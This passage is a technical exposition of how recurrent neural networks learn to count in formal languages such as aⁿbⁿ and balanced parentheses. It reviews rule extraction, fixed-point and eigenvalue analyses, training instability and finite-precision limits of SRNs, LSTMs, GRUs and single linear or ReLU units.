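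One difficulty in extracting rules from a network is sensitivity to initial conditions. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. An extractor treats hidden states in one region as the same state, but they may later separate. Kolen ran a small network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole area in which the network moves. Using smaller regions only delays the separation. The extracted machine then appears to choose at random between next states, even though the network is deterministic.

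His other reason is that the class of machine needed to describe a system can depend on how the system is observed. An observer could watch a white dot on a spinning wheel and check at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left, writing r or l. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and at a steady speed the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Pooling the records of wheels at many different speeds gives the language that contains rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n above zero. It is close to aⁿbⁿ, and like aⁿbⁿ it is context-free and not regular. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce records with three runs of nearly equal length, and the pooled language is no longer even context-free.

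The example is less damaging to rule extraction than it seems, because a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and seven with three, and a finite automaton can handle any sequence of those. The higher classes arise only when one pools wheels of every speed, whereas an extractor usually studies one network. Jacobsson credits Peter Tiňo with another possible flaw in the example. The wheel moves continuously, so the observer also divides time into steps, while a recurrent network already runs in steps.

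Another difference is that the observer's regions determine which symbols appear in the record, whereas the extractor's regions only group a trained network's hidden states. The task fixes the network's input symbols and the meaning of its output. A poor choice of regions can therefore produce a wrong machine but cannot change which strings the network accepts, so comparing the machine with the network on test strings can reveal the mistake. This comparison covers only the strings in T, so it cannot establish which class of language the network would recognise if strings could be of any length, and Kolen's warning still applies to that question.

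He makes an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain a finite automaton and then throw the network away, since the network's actual dynamics may not matter to them. Their purpose is the first of the four, so his objection applies to the other three.

### What survives for a network that counts

Casey gave a mathematical reply in 1996. As Blair and Pollack state his result, if a network robustly implements a finite automaton, dividing its state space into a fine enough grid will recover that automaton. The result applies only to robust implementations. As Tiňo and colleagues describe Casey's setting, the network operates with noise, such as a computer's rounding errors, and every loop in the automaton corresponds to a set of hidden states that attracts nearby ones. Small disturbances therefore die out, so the divergence Kolen described does not move the network from one automaton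 state to another.

The result applies only if the network implements a finite automaton, which is usually what we are trying to find out about an unknown network. It cannot apply to a network that counts without limit, because no finite automaton can do that. Such a network also could not be robust in this sense, because its hidden states lie in a bounded space. If noise of a fixed size must never turn one depth into another, the hidden states for different depths must stay a minimum distance apart, and a bounded space has room for only finitely many such states.

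Blair and Pollack do not require an exact match. They construct a series of finite machines that approximate the network in increasing detail, and if the series keeps growing they take this as evidence that no finite machine is exact. Even an early machine in the series can be informative. It may allow several paths for one string, but the network's own path is always among them, so if every path ends in rejection, the network must reject the string. From the second machine for one apparently non-regular network, they could infer that the network rejects every string ending in 1, and from the third that it accepts 10, 1010 and so on. (In practice they compute these machines on a grid of points, which makes such conclusions strong evidence and not proof.)

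Jacobsson takes a similar view. Real tasks involve finitely many strings, so a finite machine is always possible in principle, though it may not be the shortest description. Since his field extracts finite machines by design, he thinks the right question is how well a machine approximates the network, not whether it belongs to the right class. In his experiments, the machines eventually failed to predict a chaotic equation, as Kolen's argument implies. Larger machines generally predicted correctly for longer, but the number of states grew exponentially.

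Wiles and colleagues agree that regions of hidden-state space can reliably represent the states of a DFA, but point out that recurrent networks can also learn non-regular languages and generalise in ways that no DFA can. A finite machine can therefore accurately describe the behaviour of a network trained on aⁿbⁿ up to the depth tested, but this does not establish that the network is a finite automaton or that it has an unlimited counter.

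Jacobsson leaves open how to tell whether a machine's errors come from badly chosen regions or from a network that no finite machine can match. Similarly, if an extracted machine predicts eleven b's after twelve a's, it may have copied the network's mistake, or the extractor may have put the hidden states for depths 11 and 12 into one region. To find out, one has to run the network itself on twelve a's and count the b's it predicts.

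## How simple recurrent networks count

To see how a network determines how many b's to predict, we have to track its hidden state from symbol to symbol.

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in aⁿbⁿ strings with n from 1 to 11. Short strings were much more common in the training set. Of its 356 strings, 129 were ab and only seven had n = 11. The best network predicted correctly up to n = 18.

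Wiles and Elman found that the network's hidden units oscillated, although they had expected one unit to work as a counter, with a value that changed steadily in one direction as the a's came in. During the a's, one unit swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts while the other was nearly inactive. During the b's, the other unit took over and its swings grew. They compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

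### Fixed points and eigenvalues

A trained network updates its hidden state with the map F_a when it reads an a and with F_b when it reads a b. A fixed point of a map is a state that the map leaves unchanged. If the hidden state is near a fixed point of F_a, reading more a's may move it closer or farther away.

Near a fixed point, the map is almost linear. In a network with one hidden unit, a small displacement x from the fixed point becomes roughly λx after one step, λ²x after two, and so on, where λ is the eigenvalue of the map at that point. If λ is 0.5, each step halves the displacement. If λ is −0.5, each step also reverses its sign, so the state alternates between the two sides of the fixed point as it approaches. If the absolute value of λ is greater than 1, the displacement grows and the fixed point repels.

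For a single unit that receives the same symbol over and over, the map is h → f(uh + c), where u is the unit's feedback weight and c includes the effect of the symbol. The logistic function has slope h(1 − h) where its output is h, so the eigenvalue at a fixed point h* is

λ = u h*(1 − h*)

λ therefore has the same sign as u, so a unit with a negative feedback weight oscillates. Because h*(1 − h*) is at most 1/4, the fixed point can repel only if u is above 4 or below −4.

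With two hidden units, there are usually two directions in which the map only stretches, shrinks or reverses a displacement. These directions are the eigenvectors, each with its own eigenvalue. A fixed point that attracts in one direction and repels in the other is a saddle point. If the eigenvalues are complex, the state rotates around the fixed point.

### Counting with two fixed points

Wiles and colleagues plotted the path of a trained network's hidden state as it processed a⁸b⁸. Each a moved the state closer to a fixed point of F_a at (0.44, 0.03), landing on alternating sides of it. The first b moved the state close to a saddle point of F_b at (0.05, 0.41), and each later b moved it farther away, also on alternating sides. The output weights define a straight line that separates the states in which the network predicts b from those in which it predicts a. The eighth b moved the state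 across this line, so the network correctly predicted the a that begins the next string.

The network stores n as a distance. The more a's it reads, the closer its state comes to the fixed point of F_a. The state is then closer to the saddle point of F_b when the b's begin, so it takes more b's to move away from that point.

*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) identified two conditions for this counting to work beyond the training strings. This account follows the restatement in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses* (Bodén and Blair, 2001).

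Let λ_a be the eigenvalue of F_a with the larger absolute value, and λ_b the corresponding eigenvalue of F_b. The rates have to match, meaning that λ_a × λ_b = 1, so that each b undoes the contraction of exactly one a.

The fixed point of F_a also has to lie on the line along which the saddle point of F_b attracts. The first b then removes nearly all of the long distance between the two points and leaves only a small, n-dependent displacement in the repelling direction. If the fixed point of F_a lay off the line, every string would begin its b's with the same extra displacement, which for large n would be much larger than the part that records the count.

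In the network that Wiles and colleagues plotted, the two eigenvalues were −0.775 and −1.36, with a product of 1.05. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* compares four networks in the same way, including the two mentioned earlier that reached n = 8 and n = 16. The products in the table are calculated from that paper's figures.

| Movement of the state | Eigenvalue under a | Eigenvalue under b | Product | Correct up to |
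|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | n = 7 |
| Steady drift | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | n = 8 |
| Oscillation | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | n = 16 |
| Oscillation | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | n = 25 |

The oscillating networks have products close to 1 and predicted much longer strings correctly. The drifting networks count as Wiles and Elman had expected, with values that move in one direction, but their rates are badly matched. In the network that reached n = 8, F_b had no repelling point, so the table gives its eigenvalue where the state changed least. When this network processed nine a's, it crossed the line on the eighth b. Four networks are a small sample, but Bodén and Blair later checked the first condition on many more.

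### How a small mismatch limits the count

A linear example makes it possible to calculate how far a slightly mismatched network can count. Suppose the distance from the relevant fixed point is 1 at the beginning of a string, each a multiplies it by 0.70, and each b multiplies it by 1.414. The exact inverse of 0.70 is about 1.429, so the expansion is 1% too weak. After n a's and n b's the distance is

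0.70ⁿ × 1.414ⁿ = 0.9898ⁿ

The distance after the last b should be 1 again, but it falls further short as n grows. One b multiplies the distance by 1.414, so half a step is a factor of √1.414, or about 1.189. Suppose the network predicts the end of the string once the distance exceeds 1/1.189 = 0.841, which is half a step below 1. At n = 10 the distance after the last b is 0.903, and at n = 16 it is 0.849, so the network is still right. At n = 17 it is 0.840, just over half a step below 1, so the network wrongly predicts an eighteenth b.

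If each b multiplied the distance by exactly 1/0.70, the error would disappear. At any point in the string, the distance would be 0.70 to the power of the depth, so it would end at 1 for every n. Only numerical precision would then limit the count. After 100 a's the distance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Wiles and Elman moved a trained network some way towards this ideal by making small changes to its feedback weights by hand, which extended its reach to n = 85.

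The calculation ignores the signs of the eigenvalues, which give oscillating networks an advantage. With factors of −0.70 and −1.414, the displacement is always positive after the last b and negative after the b before it. The closest earlier state on the positive side is two b's back, at about half the distance. A boundary halfway between these two states, a full step below 1, would give correct answers up to n = 33. This could be one reason oscillation generalises better than steady drift, although the mismatched rates in the table are enough to explain why those two drifting networks did poorly.

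A linear model cannot predict exactly where a real network will fail. Eigenvalues describe a map only near a fixed point, but the first a's and last b's of a string put the hidden state some distance from that point, where the squashing function makes the linear approximation less accurate.

### Oscillation, spirals and drift

Bodén and Blair wanted to know which ways of counting a network finds when its two maps are less closely tied together. In an SRN, the current symbol only adds a constant to each hidden unit's input, so F_a and F_b share the same feedback matrix U. Bodén and Blair used a sequential cascaded network, which multiplies the current symbol with the previous hidden state. It is a second-order network, because it works with products of two values. In effect, each symbol has a feedback matrix of its own:

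hₜ = f(U_a hₜ₋₁ + c_a) if the symbol is a
hₜ = f(U_b hₜ₋₁ + c_b) if the symbol is b

They trained about 1,200 of these networks, each with two state units, on a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings with n from 1 to 10. They used backpropagation through time, which traces each prediction error back through a set number of earlier steps to work out how the weights should change. The networks differed in their initial weights and training settings, and each received at most 10,000 strings. Around 150 of them predicted all ten strings correctly at some point during training. With the best settings, 40 of 200 attempts succeeded.

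| | Oscillation | Spiral | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate share of solutions | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Networks analysed | 60 | 20 | none |
| Average size of eigenvalue under a | 0.68 | 0.97 | |
| Average size of eigenvalue under b | 1.42 | 1.27 | |
| Average reach after further training | n = 18.9 | n = 12.6 | |
| Longest reach | n = 29 | n = 19 | |

The oscillating networks met both conditions closely. The eigenvalues were negative, and their product averaged 0.96 (standard deviation 0.07). The average distance between the fixed point of F_a and the attracting line of F_b was 0.00. In the linear model, a typical mismatch of 4% would cause errors before n = 10, but all these networks were correct up to 10 and most could go further. The nonlinearity of the networks' actual maps, or a well-placed boundary, presumably makes up for part of the mismatch.

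In the spiralling networks, the state spirals in towards a fixed point during the a's and spirals out in the opposite direction during the b's. The fixed points of F_a and F_b were only 0.05 apart on average. The average eigenvalues were 0.48 ± 0.83i for F_a and 0.61 ± 1.08i for F_b, or a turn of about 60 degrees per symbol. The two angles have to match for the b's to undo the rotation from the a's, and they differed by only 0.03 radians, or less than two degrees.

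Their rates of contraction and expansion match less well. The averages of 0.97 and 1.27 multiply to about 1.23, which in a linear network would ruin the count within a few symbols. Bodén and Blair explain the spirals using effects further from the fixed point. In particular, the outward spiral of F_b can end in a closed loop around its fixed point, and once the state reaches this loop, further b's no longer change its distance from that point. This limits how many b's the network can count.

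SRNs with two hidden units never produced spirals. Bodén and Blair attribute this to the shared feedback matrix, and a short argument supports them. In two dimensions, the direction of rotation depends on the signs of the two off-diagonal entries in the linearised map. In an SRN, these entries are those of U multiplied by slopes of the logistic function. The slopes are always positive, so the entries have the same signs in F_a and F_b. Any rotation must therefore go the same way under both symbols, but a spiral counter needs the b's to reverse it.

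Steady drift appeared only in networks trained by tracing errors back through just three steps. Bodén and Blair left these networks out of their analysis because they generalised poorly.

The figures for reach are based on each network's best result. Bodén and Blair trained each successful network on up to 10,000 more strings with n no greater than 10, testing it on longer strings throughout. A network might do worse if its training stopped at an arbitrary point. Even so, an average reach of 18.9 is strong evidence that the oscillating networks had learned more than a list of ten strings, since the training data never required them to count past 10.

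### Opening a bracket after closing one

The strings aaa and aaaaabb both have depth 3, but they leave an oscillating network in different states. After aaa the state is near the fixed point of F_a, and after aaaaabb it is near the saddle point of F_b, in another part of the square.

An SRN that has learned aⁿbⁿ well must have different hidden states after strings such as aa and aaaabb, because its output depends only on the hidden state. In Bodén and Blair's second-order networks, the output also depends directly on the current symbol, so one state could serve for both strings. The spiralling networks come close to this, as their states after the two strings are about the same.

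For an oscillating network, balanced parentheses add a third condition. The saddle point of F_b must lie on the line through F_a's fixed point in the direction of the eigenvector for F_a's smaller eigenvalue. An a that arrives among the b's then moves the state back near F_a's fixed point and preserves the count. Bodén and Blair credit Rodriguez and colleagues with this condition and found that their own networks satisfied it.

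The second condition concerns the change from a's to b's, which every aⁿbⁿ string contains. In training, the change back from b's to a's occurs only between strings, when there is no count to preserve. Training on aⁿbⁿ therefore does not directly train a network to meet the third condition. If a network does meet it, that is a by-product of how it solved the original task.

The network in *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* that reached n = 16 was trained only on aⁿbⁿ strings, but it correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb, in which an a follows a b at depth 1. The paper calls this striking and concludes that the same dynamics are sufficient for other context-free languages. One string is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and the paper's second example, as printed, is not balanced because it has six a's and five b's.

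In a more systematic test, Bodén and Blair took 20 successful aⁿbⁿ networks of each type, oscillating and spiralling, and trained them on up to 20,000 balanced strings. Most of the training strings resembled aⁿbⁿ, while the test strings contained more re-openings. With the best settings, 6 of the 20 oscillating and 5 of the 20 spiralling networks got all 20 random test strings right. All of them kept the type of solution they had started with.

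A second test used 100 new strings and ten networks of each type (more than the six and five, so presumably some came from other settings). The oscillating networks got an average of 78 strings right and the spiralling ones 52. The best oscillating network got all 100 right, and the best spiralling one 91. A string counted as correct if, after its last symbol, the network predicted the start of the next string. Taken literally, this criterion would also pass a network that predicted an a after every b, so the scores are a better measure of whether a network detects the end of a string than of whether it avoids predicting the end too soon.

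Bodén and Blair also trained 300 networks on balanced strings from random initial weights, and none succeeded. Comparing them with the pretrained networks is slightly unfair, because the pretrained group excludes the roughly seven in eight networks that failed to learn aⁿbⁿ. But if an eighth of random networks learn aⁿbⁿ and a little over a quarter of those go on to learn balanced parentheses, about ten in 300 should get through both stages. The failure of all 300 networks trained directly on balanced strings therefore suggests that learning aⁿbⁿ first helps.

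So an aⁿbⁿ network has much of what it needs for balanced parentheses, including ways to count up, count down, and transfer the count from the first to the second. Only some networks can also transfer the count back. Bodén and Blair give scores only from after the further training, so we cannot tell from their results how many of the aⁿbⁿ networks could already do this. An extracted machine that merges the states after aaa and aaaaabb is accurate only if the network can transfer the count back.

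Bodén and Blair expected good spiralling networks to handle balanced parentheses without further conditions, because their state depends on little besides depth. However, the spiralling networks scored lower than the oscillating ones. Bodén and Blair note this conflict but do not resolve it. One possible explanation is that spiralling networks count less accurately, as their shorter reach on aⁿbⁿ suggests, and that balanced strings require more accuracy.

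The linear example supports the second part of this explanation. In it, the distance at the end of any balanced string with m pairs of brackets is 0.9898ᵐ, whatever the order of the brackets, so a string with 17 pairs that never goes deeper than 2 would cause the same error as a¹⁷b¹⁷. A network with mismatched rates would then have a limit on the number of pairs in a string rather than on its depth. The two limits are impossible to tell apart on aⁿbⁿ, because the number of pairs and the maximum depth are both n.

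### What two hidden units can represent

Setting weights by hand can show what a small network is capable of, whether or not training finds those weights. Steijvers and Grunwald (1996), in *A Recurrent Network that performs a Context-Sensitive Prediction Task*, built a second-order network with two hidden units for sequences such as baabaabaa..., where each b is followed by the same number, k, of a's. k is known once the second b arrives, so the network has to predict every later symbol correctly.

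These sequences are harder than aⁿbⁿ in one respect, because their language is not context-free. A pushdown automaton can use its stack to match the second run of a's against the first, but this empties the stack and leaves no record of k for the third run.

Steijvers and Grunwald reduced the hidden layer to a single adjustable number, z. During a run of a's, both units follow the map h → f(z(h − 1/2)), which has a fixed point at 1/2 with eigenvalue z/4. They chose z = 3.9924, so the eigenvalue is 0.9981, and both units slowly approach 1/2 from below without crossing it. When a b arrives, the second unit continues from where the first unit was and goes one step further, while the first unit starts again. At the end of the next run of a's, the second unit has taken exactly twice as many steps as the first. A straight line separates the states with this ratio from the others, and the network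 predicts a b in those states.

The network was correct for every k from 1 to 120. It counts by steady drift, which did so badly in the trained networks, and uses no repelling fixed point. Drift can therefore support a long count if the weights are right. Steijvers and Grunwald did not try to train the network, and they stress that their result does not show whether a learning method could find such weights. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* later described trained SRNs that copy and store counts as well as counting up and down, so training can find some solutions of this kind.

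### Why further training can destroy a solution

Wiles and Elman tested their 20 networks at three points during training. After one million symbols, nine had learned the language up to n = 7 and one had reached n = 11. The others repeated their input. After two million, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. After three million, none was correct beyond n = 11. The networks that had generalised earlier had lost their solutions, and many had gone back to repeating their input.

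These networks had learned aⁿbⁿ but went back to "any a's, then any b's" as they continued training on the same strings, so rules extracted from a network describe it only at the moment of extraction.

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues (1999) investigated why the solution is so unstable. They trained SRNs with two hidden units on strings up to n = 10 and counted a network as successful if it was correct up to n = 12. The success rate was 60% with the best settings and around 20% on average. Every network that generalised used oscillation. About 200 successful sets of weights were versions of one solution, and they fell into eight groups, which correspond to the eight ways of swapping the two hidden units and reversing their scales.

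To count far, the network has to fit many distinguishable swings into a bounded space. The unit that counts a's therefore needs an eigenvalue slightly above −1, so that its swings shrink slowly, and the unit that counts b's needs one slightly below −1, so that its swings grow slowly. The value −1 is a bifurcation point, where a small change in the weights switches the fixed point between attracting and repelling. Good solutions lie close to this point, with one unit on each side, and a weight change that pushes a unit across it destroys the count.

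Backpropagation works badly in this region. Each weight change is proportional to the gradient, which measures how steeply the error varies with the weight. Bodén and colleagues calculated the gradient around a successful solution and found that it changed abruptly in both size and direction near the border. During training, the weights first moved smoothly towards the border, then fluctuated, and finally made a large jump out of the useful region. The jumps did not correlate with differences in length between consecutive strings, which the researchers had suspected might be the cause. Tracing errors back through more steps, up to twelve, kept networks near the solution for longer.

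Hill-climbing, which does not follow the gradient, avoids the problem. It changes the weights at random and keeps a change only if the network then predicts a set of test strings better. Wiles and colleagues describe experiments from 1998 in which Bradley Tonkes, Blair and Wiles used this method to train networks that learned aⁿbⁿ stably. The networks sometimes improved by several levels at once. One jumped from n = 42 to n = 49, a string 14 symbols longer than any it had previously encountered.

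## How gated networks count, and where the count fails

An SRN has to fit every count into hidden values between 0 and 1, so the differences between those values become very small in deep strings. An LSTM also has memory cells, whose values are not limited to this range, so a cell can store the depth as an ordinary number.

### A memory cell that stores the depth

At each step, the value c of a memory cell changes as follows:

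cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ
hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of a proposed value, c̃, it adds. The output gate o controls how much of the result goes into the hidden state h. Each gate is a logistic function of the current symbol and the previous hidden state, so it lies between 0 and 1. The proposed value is a tanh function of the same inputs, so it lies between −1 and 1.

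*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes the settings that turn this cell into a counter. With f = 1 the cell keeps all of its old value, and with i = 1 it adds all of the proposed value, which must be +1 for a and −1 for b. The table shows the cell's values on aaabbb, with the output gate at 1.

| | a | a | a | b | b | b |
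|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| proposed value c̃ | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| cell value c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| hidden value h | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

The hidden value is nearly the same at depths 2 and 3, but the network only has to detect whether the depth is zero. Any threshold between 0 and 0.76 separates zero from the other depths.

The gates and the proposed value are all at the ends of their ranges, where the functions are nearly flat, so a small change in the weights makes little difference. Weiss and colleagues argue that this makes the solution fairly easy to reach and keep, unlike the SRN's, which lies next to a bifurcation. A logistic function never quite reaches 1, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 for inputs above about 18.

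The same cell also returns to zero on aababb, which is balanced but not of the form aⁿbⁿ, so the counter alone doesn't distinguish the two languages. The counter machine that Weiss and colleagues define for aⁿbⁿ uses three states to keep the a's before the b's, and checks the counter only at the end. A machine for balanced parentheses can use the same counter with two states, one of which is a trap state that it enters if a b arrives when the counter is at zero.

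Weiss and colleagues also trained LSTMs to accept or reject strings, but their labels could not show which of these machines an LSTM had learned. To make a string that should be rejected, they drew the number of a's and the number of b's separately and made sure the two differed. Every string in the training and test sets had all its a's before its b's, so a network that accepted all balanced strings, or all strings with equally many a's and b's, would also have had a perfect score.

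### Why GRUs and tanh networks cannot keep adding

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM that combines the roles of the forget and input gates in one gate, z:

hₜ = zₜ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) h̃ₜ

The two weights add up to 1, so the new value is an average of the old value and the proposed one, h̃. It always stays between −1 and 1, and the unit can't add anything without losing part of what it had stored. Suppose z is always 0.9 and h̃ is +1 for a and −1 for b. On aaabbb the unit goes through 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.14, 0.03 and −0.07. The steps up shrink as the value rises, and the steps down don't match them, so the final value depends on n. A GRU can vary its gate to compensate, but Weiss and colleagues point out that this requires precise intermediate settings, which are much harder to find and maintain.

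An SRN that uses tanh has the same limited range. It can make its steps small enough to fit the counts in its training strings, but higher counts reach the curved part of the function.

Weiss and colleagues prove that an SRN can't use hidden units as binary digits, with positive values for 1 and negative values for 0, if the counter has at least three digits and must go up for one symbol (a) and down for another (b). The symbol only adds a constant to each unit's input, so replacing b with a always shifts the middle digit's input in the same direction. From 001, counting up gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so a must make the middle digit's input higher than b does. But from 011, counting up gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so a must make it lower, which contradicts the first requirement.

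### What finite precision implies about "for all n"

A network with d hidden values of p bits each has at most 2ᵖᵈ hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. Weiss and colleagues conclude that finite-precision GRUs and SRNs can recognise only regular languages, whereas LSTMs can count without limit. No choice of weights would let such a GRU recognise aⁿbⁿ for every n.

How a network stores its count matters much more than how many states are available. Two 32-bit values already allow 2⁶⁴ states, so a shortage of states does not explain why these networks fail so early. An SRN that multiplies a distance by 0.70 for each a exhausts double precision after about 100 a's. An LSTM counter needs only about log₂ n bits to reach n, so with the 53 bits of double precision it can count to about 9 × 10¹⁵.

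A real LSTM cannot count without limit. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a cell that adds 1 at each step gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the next whole number has no exact representation and rounds back down. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) constructs a recurrent network that simulates a counter machine, and explicitly allows the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, because the counts can grow in proportion to that length.

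An LSTM's weights can therefore define a procedure that works for all n if precision grows with the input, even though the same weights eventually fail on any particular computer. For a cell with fully saturated gates, the rule for all n is still the better description, because its only exceptions lie beyond 16 million and come from the number format. But most trained cells do not have fully saturated gates, and their counts fail much earlier.

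### From short training strings to long test strings

Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001) that LSTMs did better on context-free languages than earlier recurrent networks, including some with specialised designs. They also taught an LSTM aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free and requires a second counter. A 2002 follow-up, *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, used a training method that also tracks the uncertainty of the weights. After training on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with n up to 10, its networks were correct for n up to and beyond 1,000.

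Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten hidden units, on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256 and then began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. The GRU began accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ at n = 39, well inside its training range.

Recognising aⁿbⁿ by counting requires only one switch, from counting up to counting down. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether networks could count up and down repeatedly. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and SRNs with three hidden units on 10,000 strings of balanced parentheses, each 2 to 50 symbols long. At every step, the networks had to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. On 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols, nine of ten LSTMs made no mistakes and the tenth got one string wrong. An LSTM with a single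 hidden unit also learned the language.

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) tested this claim on 100 balanced strings of 1,000 symbols. It used networks with only one hidden unit, including ReLU networks, which replace the squashing function with max(0, x) and so have no upper limit on their output. The table shows median scores for Suzgun and colleagues and averages for El-Naggar and colleagues.

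| Network | Suzgun and colleagues, 52–100 symbols | El-Naggar and colleagues, 52–100 symbols | First error in strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | at symbol 917 |
| ReLU | not tested | 74.2% | at symbol 872 |
| GRU | 84.4% | 92.5% | at symbol 473 |
| SRN | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |

The LSTM's perfect score on strings of up to 100 symbols does not show that it can count without limit, because no LSTM or GRU got any of the 1,000-symbol strings entirely right. One ReLU network got 4% of them right, but ReLU networks trained so unreliably that El-Naggar and colleagues kept only the best ten of 30.

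El-Naggar and colleagues add that this kind of test does not fully test recognition, because no test string closes a bracket that is not open. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which sets transformers the same kind of task, gives a reason to worry less about this. A string belongs to the language exactly when each of its symbols is permitted where it occurs, so a network that always predicts the right set of next symbols also decides membership. Every step has to be checked, though, because a string such as abba ends at depth zero even though its second b closes a bracket that is not open.

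Using sets of permitted symbols as targets also gives the network more information than plain examples do. Suppose the training string is aabb. If the target after aab is "b only", the network learns that no string in the language begins with aaba. If the target is "a or b", it learns that a can follow b. Either target distinguishes aⁿbⁿ from balanced parentheses, even if the training set contains no rejected strings and no strings where a follows b.

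### How the count drifts

An LSTM cell doesn't round its value to the nearest whole number, so small errors can build up. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b. After aⁿbⁿ this cell holds 0.01n instead of zero. At about n = 50 the error reaches 0.5, and a network with its threshold there starts to predict an extra b. Their own LSTM made this kind of mistake after n = 256, which a steady mismatch of about 0.002 per pair would explain.

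A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error. Suppose that f is 0.999 and the steps are exactly +1 and −1. The cell then loses 0.1% of its value at every symbol, so it loses more when the count is high. After aⁿbⁿ it holds

−(1 − 0.999ⁿ)² / 0.001

which is roughly −n²/1000 for small n. A network that expects another b whenever the cell is above 0.5 is correct up to n = 22. At n = 23 the cell has already fallen to 0.48 with one b still to come, and the network predicts the end too early.

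The two faults look alike on aⁿbⁿ, except for the direction of the error, but they affect balanced strings differently. Mismatched steps, like an SRN's mismatched rates, cause an error that depends only on the number of pairs. The leaking forget gate causes an error that also depends on how the pairs are nested. The cell ends 0.47 too low after a²²b²², but only 0.02 too low after ab repeated 22 times.

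El-Naggar and colleagues looked for such differences using strings of 2,000 symbols, each made by repeating a block of j a's followed by j b's, with j between 10 and 1,000. The LSTMs and GRUs stayed correct for longer when j was small, so their errors depended on depth. For j = 500, the first block should end at symbol 1,000. Most LSTMs predicted its end slightly too early, as they would if a gate leaked, while GRUs failed soon after the b's began. ReLU networks failed mostly at symbol 1,000, because the count had not yet returned to zero. El-Naggar and colleagues briefly inspected the LSTMs and found few with any saturated gates.

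These measurements suggest a more faithful rule than either "n b's after n a's" or a list of exceptions, one that includes the sizes of the steps and the leak along with the counter. It would still be short, and it would predict both the long run of correct answers and the point where they stop.

### When a single unit counts exactly

For the simplest networks, we know exactly which weights count without error. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) studied one linear unit with no squashing function. The unit starts at zero, and for each symbol it multiplies its value by U, then adds α for an a or β for a b. It accepts a string if its final value is exactly zero. They proved that the unit accepts all strings with equally many a's and b's, and no others, if and only if U = 1 and β = −α.

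Very few strings are needed to establish these conditions. If ab ends at zero, then Uα + β = 0, so β = −Uα. Substituting this into the value after aabb gives

U³α + U²α + Uβ + β = Uα(U² − 1)

This must also be zero. U and α can't be zero, because the unit has to reject a and b on their own, so U is 1 or −1. If U were −1, the unit would return to zero after aa and accept it. So U = 1 and β = −α.

A linear unit that accepts ab and aabb and rejects a, b and aa must accept exactly the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, in any order, including abba. The examples also fit aⁿbⁿ, which excludes abba, so the network's design determines how it generalises.

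This works only if the unit reaches exactly zero, and ordinary training doesn't require that. El-Naggar and colleagues trained linear units to decide whether a string has more opening than closing brackets, which requires only a value on the correct side of a threshold. After training on strings of four symbols, all ten units without a bias term were perfect on the training set but averaged 89.3% on strings of 50 symbols. Training on strings of eight symbols raised that average to 92.7%. The weights moved closer to the exact conditions as the training strings got longer but generally did not meet them.

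A single ReLU unit cannot go below zero, so it counts differently. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that it counts exactly if and only if U = 1, β = −α and α > 0. It then accepts a language called semi-Dyck-1, which consists of balanced strings with any number of extra closing brackets inserted anywhere.

| Exact counter | aababb | abba | abb |
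|---|---|---|---|
| One linear unit | accept | accept | reject |
| One ReLU unit | accept | reject | accept |
| Both units at zero | accept | reject | reject |

Neither unit recognises balanced parentheses by itself, but the two together do. The linear unit ends at zero only if the string has equal numbers of a's and b's. In that case, the ReLU unit ends at zero only if the depth never went below zero, because a b that arrives when the unit is already at zero does not lower it, so it ends above zero.

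El-Naggar and colleagues confirmed that a ReLU unit with the exact weights made no mistakes on balanced strings of 1,000 symbols. They then trained 35 units from random weights on balanced strings of 2 to 50 symbols, using squared error. Only twelve learned anything substantial, and these got an average of 0.4% of the 1,000-symbol strings right. Units that started from the exact weights did little better, averaging 1.2%, because other weights give a lower training error and training moved the units away from the exact ones.

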